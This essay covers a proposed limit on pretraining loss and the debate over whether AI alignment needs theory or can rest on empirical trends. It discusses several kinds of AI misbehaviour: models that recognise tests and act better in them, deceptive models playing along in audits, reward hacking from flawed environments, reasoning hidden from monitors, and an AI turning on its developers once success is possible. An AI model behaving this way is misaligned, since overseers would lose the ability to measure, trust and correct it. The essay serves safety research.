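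ECI growth did speed up earlier, while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that ECI scores for OpenAI models began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The rate for Anthropic's models doubled about a year later. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both increases and that Anthropic adopted it later.

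On 5 December three METR researchers offered a possible reason for the mismatch, in a note that received less review than METR's reports. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as long written reasoning. Better use of those tokens can raise benchmark scores even if the base model hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they reflect this skill as well as the base model's quality.

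Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year. Before 2026, lower loss might have contributed 2 of those points and better use of tokens 13. If the contribution from loss then grew sevenfold to 14 points while the contribution from token use fell to 1, the index would still rise by 15. This is possible, but the two changes would have to cancel almost exactly, so the hypothesis needs independent evidence. Epoch AI found some when scores on WeirdML V2, unlike its other measures, did not accelerate with the arrival of reasoning models. WeirdML V2 gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, so it may leave little room for the skills that reinforcement learning improved. Testing OpenAI's 2026 models with strict limits on output tokens would provide more direct evidence, because scores under those limits should show the break if METR's researchers are right.

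### Loss per token depends on the tokenizer

Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, which lowers the loss per token. The table shows three hypothetical models that predict the same 1,000 bytes of code equally well, each with a total loss of 190 nats.

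| Average bytes per token | Number of tokens | Loss per token, nats | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.274 |
| 4 | 250 | 0.76 | 0.274 |
| 3 | 333 | 0.57 | 0.274 |

Under a limit of 0.70 nats per token, the third model would be forbidden, while the first would seem less advanced than GPT-4. A company could also use longer tokens to raise its loss per token, moving away from the limit without making its model any worse. Measuring loss per byte solves this, and several OpenAI employees replied to the proposal's critics that the change would not be hard.

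The companies would still need to measure loss on the same text. The losses of 0.237 for Anthropic's best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, and 0.761 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were measured on different data sets, so they don't show which base model is better. A shared test set would have to be secret or newer than every model's training data. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, think a reasonable third party could produce one fairly easily.

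### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect progress from reinforcement learning. The table gives pretraining losses and scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them. Losses are comparable only within a company. The scores are not strictly comparable between companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration.

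| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Within each company, models with lower loss tend to score higher, but the exceptions are large enough that a loss limit could block a weaker model and permit a stronger one. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted o3, which scored 12 points higher.

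The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that companies can raise their measured loss at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to seek high scores. The company links some recent alignment incidents to flawed environments.

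In support, Kaplan compares four Claude models that entered post-training at the same time. In automated audits, models with stronger base models had lower, and so better, scores for misaligned behaviour. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't test the choice a limit would create. To test that, researchers would have to audit two equally capable models, one with a stronger base and the other with more reinforcement learning.

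Pachocki's concern about monitoring is a reason for a loss limit that capability scores don't capture, because models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning. Much of o3's advantage over GPT-4.5 came from written reasoning, which a monitor can at least read. If hidden reasoning is the main danger, it could make sense for the limit to stop GPT-4.5 before o3. Kaplan accepts that stronger base models may hide more of their reasoning, but expects better pretraining to improve the models that monitor them too. Nobody has yet published a measurement of which effect is larger.

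Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: capability after post-training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already begun to publish related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of research done by AI and how the company divides its compute. Both companies have also agreed to give outside evaluators access similar to that of staff. Kaplan would combine these checks with a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period before a newly trained model may work on AI capabilities research.

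### How easily could a company game the limit?

Larsen and colleagues describe an extreme case, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite on any text containing the letter, but it could still be extremely capable.

A company could use a less obvious trick and reserve 10% of the probability at every step for a meaningless token that never occurs in real text. This would multiply the probability of every correct token by 0.9, adding −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats to the loss. A model at 0.68 would appear to be at 0.785, behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The company could restore exactly the original behaviour by discarding the meaningless token whenever the model generates text. An auditor with access to the model's probabilities could find this quickly.

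Other changes are harder to judge because they have legitimate uses. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training and using text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token at a time. Larsen and colleagues also list training on several future tokens at once. Any of these could raise a company's measured loss or leave it without a clear meaning. Larsen and colleagues conclude that a limit would depend either on the companies' good faith or on auditors who can read the training code and data. The auditors might also have to train a model further to bring out abilities that a company had concealed.

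Kaplan argues that an index of finished models' capabilities is harder to game. To look weaker on it, a company must sell a worse product or deliberately misreport its results, and an audit is more likely to catch misreporting. The drawback is that a developer can measure these capabilities only after training ends, whereas it can measure loss before reinforcement learning starts.

### How much would a limit slow progress?

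A loss limit would leave companies free to improve their models after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress that would allow, using 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models, corrected for differences between tokenizers, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date.

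The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). Measuring loss on web text instead of code made little difference, which weakens Ord's objection to using code, though only for open models.

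If the estimate carried over to the leading companies, a loss limit would roughly halve the rate of improvement, to about 14 points over two years instead of 27. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate does carry over, because none of the 19 developers was working under a limit. Companies that could no longer improve their base models would presumably spend more on post-training, which would make progress faster than the estimate suggests. But post-training might also run out of easy gains without better base models, which would make progress slower.

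Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find other ways around the limit. They still favour a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model to a lower loss than today's models for at least the next few months. They think the risks already justify slowing down, so the exact limit and the meaning of each point on the curve matter less. An incomplete rule could also establish a common standard, to which companies could later add limits on post-training and fixes for any gaming that auditors find.

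Larsen and colleagues worry more that research would continue while the limit held. Suppose companies stopped at 0.70 for a year and pretraining methods kept improving at the recent rate of 0.156 a year. Once the limit was lifted, a company could reach about 0.54 in a single training run, a drop as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because some discoveries depend on training large models, but the unused methods could also leak or be stolen in the meantime. They note that nearly every proposal for slowing AI has a similar problem, and that the delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from the later jump outweighs the benefit of the extra time. They would support the limit much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

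## Could alignment rest on empirical regularities instead of foundational theory?

A limit on loss would give safety researchers more time, but they disagree about how to use it. Some would measure how today's models behave and extrapolate to stronger ones. Others first want a foundational theory, a mathematical account of learning or agency from which they could derive a system's properties before anyone builds it. The history of scaling laws seems to favour measurement, through an argument by analogy:

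1. Researchers expected to need a theory of learning to predict how well large neural networks would perform.
2. They predicted it instead by extrapolating from measurements of smaller networks.
3. Making an AI system safe is similar enough to predicting its performance.
4. Researchers can therefore probably make AI systems safe by relying on measured regularities, without a foundational theory.

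The record supports only weaker versions of the first two statements. Most learning theorists hoped to explain why networks generalise rather than to forecast a particular network's loss, and measurements have predicted loss much better than new abilities. Still, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind says the whole field has advanced mainly by trying things and keeping what performed well, without the scientific foundations of a mature discipline.

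The main dispute is over whether safety, like performance, can be achieved by trial and error. A defender of theory can accept everything else, because if trial and error can never make a powerful system safe, its success in making models more capable is irrelevant. The history of scaling laws is still evidence against the general assumption that nobody can predict a system without first understanding it.

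### Findings that outlast the models

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on the first scaling laws for language models. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argues that safety research needs constant contact with real systems because there are too many possible systems and failures to explore "from the armchair alone". It gives two examples of theory misleading researchers. Many researchers long expected neural networks to get stuck at local minima, parameter settings that no small change improves although much better settings exist elsewhere, but local minima turned out not to stop networks from learning. Researchers also failed to anticipate adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a network fail.

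Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, made a more detailed case in a 2022 series of essays called *More Is Different for AI*. He argues that findings often remain true even after larger models acquire new abilities. Researchers discovered adversarial examples in 2013. By 2022, networks had gained pretraining and the ability to learn a task from a few examples, but as far as Steinhardt knew, all of them were still vulnerable. The main partial remedy was still to train networks on such adversarial examples. From about 2016, researchers also found that pretraining reduced the amount of data a network needed for a new task. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected models that need only a handful of examples.

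His example of findings that generalized the furthest comes from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, a group of researchers chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, although some colleagues doubted that they could learn much about complex organisms from something so simple. The work led to basic discoveries in molecular biology that also held for humans, who have about 30 trillion cells, compared with one in a bacterium.

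Steinhardt applies this to a model trained on human feedback, which might learn to do what people want or might learn to fool them. If a thousand patterns of behaviour fit the training equally well, ten yes-or-no facts about the model are enough to identify the right one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, it takes a thousand facts. He expects the number of plausible patterns to be fairly small, because networks that are good at a task tend to generalise in a few natural ways. But the model's answers alone may not supply the facts needed, since a model that fools people can give the same answers as one that helps them. He hopes to get these facts from interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings.

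One weakness of the biological analogy is that the virus researchers already knew a good deal about complex organisms and were looking for mechanisms shared with them. An alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that humans reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers are closer to the alien's position, because they have no superhuman system to compare with their current ones. Steinhardt also lists findings that lasted but does not count those that didn't, such as the inverse-scaling trends that reversed in larger models.

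### The case for theory

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has long argued that alignment needs better concepts before it needs better measurements. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) calls the process of finding such concepts "deconfusion". He gives the example of infinity, which even the best mathematicians in 1700 could not reason about consistently. If 8 plus infinity equals infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that 8 is zero. Later mathematicians solved the problem with concepts that students now learn routinely. Soares thinks the ideas of "optimization" and of "aiming" an AI system at a goal are still confused in this way.

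Developers could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, without clearing up the confusion. Evolution produced human intelligence without any theory guiding it. It selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up with goals only correlated with this, and many now use birth control. Soares worries that developers who select for good behaviour could similarly get a system whose goals are only correlated with good behaviour.

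Soares's main historical example supports both sides. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic effects by experiment and recorded them in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed them into a few equations, and Soares argues that this let the field build on them quickly and reliably. But Faraday made the discoveries without the equations. Soares also concedes that the case for MIRI's own work rests mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Outsiders therefore have little evidence for judging its progress, and critics complain that the work has produced no testable predictions about current systems.

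Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers can learn a lot from weak systems but must get alignment right on the "first critical try" with a system powerful enough to kill everyone, because they would get no second chance. He does not ask for proof or certainty, and would accept a powerful system with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He also expects that ordinary science would solve the problem given a hundred years and unlimited retries. So he objects mainly to relying on experiments when the most important one can't be repeated.

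### Definitions that survive pressure

In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth (2022) looks for what a theory could add: definitions that hold up under any amount of optimisation, which the essay calls "True Names". It starts with a story about a Soviet nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and huge, useless ones when they rewarded total weight. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

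The essay's example is a device that must not leak its internal signals by radio. An engineer might require zero correlation between the signal and the leak. Suppose the signal is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, and the device emits a pulse whenever the signal is not 0. The correlation is zero because a pulse is as likely to accompany −1 as 1. But an eavesdropper who hears no pulse knows that the signal is 0. Averaged over all three values, the eavesdropper learns 0.92 of the signal's 1.58 bits. Mutual information measures every kind of dependence, so if it is zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signal from the leak.

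In the comments on *Why Agent Foundations?*, one reader objects that nobody can confirm zero mutual information by measurement. If two unrelated coins both land heads, heads, tails, the mutual information estimated from the sample is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. Wentworth replies that small errors do little harm. If a proxy is within 0.1 of the true value for every possible action, the action with the highest proxy score is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. Serious failures require a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere, usually outside the conditions in which people tested it. Another commenter adds that an engineer may overlook a channel, such as vibrations, but that a good definition can guide the search for such channels.

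Wentworth concedes that people sometimes succeed without the right definition. Competition and reputation gave buyers good nails before economists had a formal theory of markets, and one type of encryption looked secure long before anyone proved that it was. But people also got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and often noticed only after the damage was done.

### Guarantees about agents

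Vanessa Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove that a particular design is aligned, or at least support the claim as strongly as cryptographers support theirs. Kosoy (2023) explains in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a proof would reduce the problem to checking the proof's assumptions, though it would not bring certainty. Kosoy also thinks that researchers cannot learn from data alone how far a result extends to new scales and algorithms.

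Some alignment research seeks guarantees rather than forecasts. Soares compares one kind of alignment theory to interval arithmetic, in which a computer returns a lower and an upper limit for each result. For example, it might report that the square root of a number between 2 and 3 lies between 1.41 and 1.74. The method doesn't make calculations faster, but it ensures that the error cannot be larger than the range. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes quantitative guarantees for AI systems based on a formal definition of safety, a model of the world, and a verifier.

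Most of the guarantees learning theorists have offered for neural networks were too loose to be useful. Guarantees are even harder to obtain for agents, because an agent's actions can be irreversible. Kosoy gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action A leads permanently to a good state and action B permanently to a bad one, while in the other the results are swapped. No learner can be sure of doing well in both, because it has to act before it knows which world it is in and can't undo the result. Many standard results therefore assume that every mistake can be undone. Kosoy's programme aims to do without that assumption, but in 2023 most of the work had not been done.

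### Nothing in alignment works like loss

A developer can compute a language model's loss on any text exactly, because the text contains the right answer to every prediction. Yudkowsky makes the same point about beliefs in general when he says that reality "hits back" at wrong predictions. Alignment has no comparable set of right answers. If people judge a model's behaviour, a response that deceives them can get the same approval as a good one. Anthropic's audit scores for misaligned behaviour, for example, depend on which scenarios the auditors chose and what they counted as misbehaviour.

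Proponents of measurement can answer that loss, too, was only a convenient substitute for what developers wanted, though it turned out to track many abilities. Researchers can likewise measure parts of alignment, such as how often a model gives harmful answers or how well a weaker model supervises it. In *Measuring and Forecasting Risks*, Steinhardt argues that such measurements let people compare models and hold them to safety standards, which gives developers a reason to invest in safety.

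Those are good reasons to measure specific misbehaviours, but forecasting each of them doesn't forecast alignment as a whole. Loss covers every token of the test text, whereas a list of known misbehaviours omits any that nobody has thought of. A misbehaviour missing from the list could be common even if every one on it is rare.

A model's understanding of human values, which is one part of alignment, may improve as its loss falls. Anthropic expects larger models to form a more accurate picture of these values, because learning about them is much like learning about any other subject. But a model can know what people value without acting on it. The UK AI Security Institute warns in its research agenda *Learning Theory* that a model can have a low training loss yet act unsafely in other situations, for example when an adversary supplies the worst possible prompt.

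### Smooth averages and rare failures

Scaling laws forecast loss averaged over many tokens, so a few terrible predictions hardly affect the result, but safety can depend on a single action. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests, that limit is 0.1%. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail up to a million times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, the tester would need about three billion clean tests.

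Rare failures can follow regular patterns, as the extreme-value forecasts of harmful responses showed, but those forecasts extended only to about a thousand times the scale of the tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to avoid waiting for failures. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, its researchers would track structure as it forms inside the model during training, then use that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure on a given range of inputs. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate. This is still a plan, but it would combine theory with measurement where ordinary tests are weakest.

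Both methods assume that researchers can estimate the probability of the failure in advance. Yudkowsky describes a possible exception, in which an AI system turns against its developers only when it has a real chance of success. Weaker systems never have that chance, so testers would see no failures in them, rather than a low rate that rises with scale.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, extrapolating from the measured trend is misleading. For example, a model might misbehave in 10% of the situations it takes to be real but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests.

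| Share of tests the model recognises | Misbehaviour measured in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 8.2% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.9% | 10% |

If each new model recognises more tests than the last, the measured rate of misbehaviour falls steadily. A curve fitted to that rate would forecast further improvement, even though the models' behaviour in real use has not changed.

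Claude Fable 5.2 did well in the audits that Kaplan compared, perhaps partly because it recognised that it was being tested. We cannot tell from the scores alone how much of the result came from this and how much from better behaviour.

Researchers can also measure recognition and correct for it. In the last row of the table, 1,000 tests would include about 100 that the model did not recognise, and it would misbehave in about 10 of those. That gives the true rate of 10%, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. The correction works only if researchers can tell which tests the model recognised. A model may not mention that it recognised a test, and newer models are getting better at reasoning without writing down the steps.

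In 2023, Anthropic described the extreme case, in which a model that passes even very hard tests, including traps that tempt it to misbehave, could be either well aligned or "playing along". Suppose a tester puts the chance of deception at 10%. If deceptive and honest models pass equally often, the estimate should stay at 10% however many tests the model passes. Anthropic thought interpretability might distinguish the two, but other approaches almost certainly could not. It also proposed deliberately training small, harmless models to be deceptive, so that researchers could measure how such tendencies change with scale.

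Steinhardt accepts that nobody could rely on measurements of a deceptive AI much smarter than people, so he would try to keep training from ever producing one. That requires signs of deception to appear while models are still bad at hiding it, or at least while researchers can detect it by examining the models' internals. Yudkowsky expects many of the problems of very capable systems to appear only after models have learned to hide problems. Nobody has measured whether the problems or the ability to hide them comes first in such systems.

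### Turning a measurement into a target

The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote that any statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). If researchers find a measurement that tracks alignment in today's models, developers will want to train models to do well on it, and it may then stop tracking alignment.

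Scaling laws for loss have held up under heavy optimisation because the loss measures exactly what developers want the model to do, which is predict text, and they test it on text it wasn't trained on. Alignment measurements are usually proxies, and a flaw in a proxy can go unnoticed until someone optimises hard for it. Suppose one response in 1,000 exploits a flaw in a reward model and gets the top score. If a developer picks the best of 10 responses to each prompt, the flaw affects 1% of prompts. If the developer picks the best of 1,000, it affects 63%.

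*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers cannot know in advance when further optimisation will start to make results worse, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on how far anyone optimises it. The experiments on reward overoptimisation suggest a less pessimistic view, since the decline in true scores followed a formula that also predicted the effects of stronger optimisation. But a developer fitting such a formula for a real product would need true scores from people, who can be fooled.

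Another way to protect a measurement is to keep it out of training, as researchers do with held-out text. Yudkowsky warns that training against a detector of dangerous thoughts partly selects for dangerous thoughts that are harder to detect. Keeping the detector out of training helps, but selection can still happen afterward. A company that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the cleanest audit has selected for passing the audit, even if it trained none of them on the audit.

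### The cost of a wrong forecast

Developers who followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size wasted a lot of compute. DeepMind could have reached Gopher's loss with about half the compute, according to the refitted Chinchilla constants. But further experiments revealed the mistake within about two years, and DeepMind trained a better model.

If a safety forecast is wrong, no one might be able to correct the mistake afterward. If forecasts are right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 forecasts is 64%. If the forecasts are of a model's loss, a company will probably waste some money. For a failure that could kill everyone, 95% is far too low. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) therefore uses the history of steam engines to argue that safety needs theory. Engineers could improve the engines by tinkering, he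 argues, but they needed science to prevent disasters.

However, a wrong theory could be just as fatal. A safety proof fails if one of its assumptions is false, and developers might discover this only when they run the system. Kosoy accepts that researchers would have to check the assumptions in the actual implementation, and much of that checking would be measurement. The danger of irreversible errors is therefore a reason to be cautious with both kinds of evidence, but not in itself a reason to prefer theory.

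Developers can also limit the harm from forecasting errors by scaling up in small steps. Forecasting the behavior of a model with twice the compute of the last one is safer than forecasting that of a model with a thousand times as much, and developers can stop if the result differs from the forecast. This works as long as danger grows gradually. Yudkowsky expects that a rapid gain in capabilities could break many safety properties at about the same time, which would leave little time to react between steps.

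### Using theory to choose the curve

Few people on either side want only theory or only data. Kosoy thinks combining them can be extremely powerful for extrapolation, even if the theory cannot produce numbers by itself. The extreme-value forecasts, for example, used theory for the shape of the curve and tests for the constants.

Measurements often can't determine the shape of a scaling curve, and the shape changes the forecast. Suppose three models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, misbehave in 8%, 4% and 2% of tests. A power law without a floor forecasts 0.5% for a model with 100 times the compute of the largest. If the last two rates were really 4.1% and 2.3%, a power law with a floor of 0.76% would fit exactly and forecast 1.1% for the same model. With 1,000 tests per model, the standard error of a 2% rate is 0.44 points, so the tester cannot tell these cases apart.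 A theory that explained why some misbehaviour must remain, or why it need not, could show whether there is a floor without the very large number of tests otherwise needed.

Such a theory need not cover every possible agent. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* argues for assuming that future systems will be neural networks. Researchers could then look for regularities in how networks learn and scale, and test them on existing networks. The risk is that these regularities might not hold for a different kind of system.

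*You Are What You Eat* (2025) is also about trained networks, but it calls for more than empirical regularities. Developers try to align models by choosing their training data, and the paper argues that they need to know how data shapes a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. It acknowledges that this understanding may be unnecessary or too hard to achieve. It argues for trying anyway, because people should not expect to handle a powerful and dangerous technology safely with only a shallow, empirical understanding.

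### Warnings without proof

Measured regularities can also give early warning of danger, even if they can't prove that anything is safe. Anthropic hoped to model how dangerous tendencies vary with scale so that it could anticipate them before they suddenly appeared. The proposed loss limit similarly uses a regularity as a reason to stop and check.

This use is less vulnerable to evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better, which mostly makes the measured rate too low. A high or rising rate is therefore still a good reason to stop, although a low rate is weak evidence of safety. Some warnings will be false, and a company under commercial pressure may find reasons to explain warnings away.

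A warning system also fails if the danger has no early signs. Anthropic notes that the most pessimistic scenarios, in which alignment is practically unsolvable, might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concludes that developers should assume they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they are not. Measured trends can contribute to that evidence, but both kinds of scenario would produce good trends at first.

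### Thought experiments where trends change

Steinhardt defends extrapolation but also explains when not to trust it. In *Thought Experiments Provide a Third Anchor* (2022), he argues that larger systems often acquire abilities that nobody designed and that earlier trends did not suggest, so current models are an incomplete guide to future ones. He also uses humans as a point of comparison, and his third anchor is thought experiments about what an ideal optimiser would do.

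A thought experiment can raise the possibility of deception before any measurement suggests it. Testing a model that cannot recognise a test would not suggest that better models might behave well only during tests. Researchers can see this possibility by asking what a capable system would do if its goals differed from its developers' and it knew they would retrain it for showing this. The argument doesn't establish that any system will behave this way, or when, but it gives researchers a reason to measure whether models recognise tests before they take a falling rate of misbehaviour as evidence that the problem is going away.

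Yudkowsky allows for a similar combination. If researchers correctly predicted which problems would appear in more capable systems, they could try to produce those problems in weaker models and study them there. He doubts that they would predict all the dangerous ones, or that solutions found in weaker models would still work in a much more capable system. Experiments can test the second doubt over a limited range, by checking whether a solution developed on small models also works on larger ones, but they cannot show that researchers have predicted every dangerous problem.
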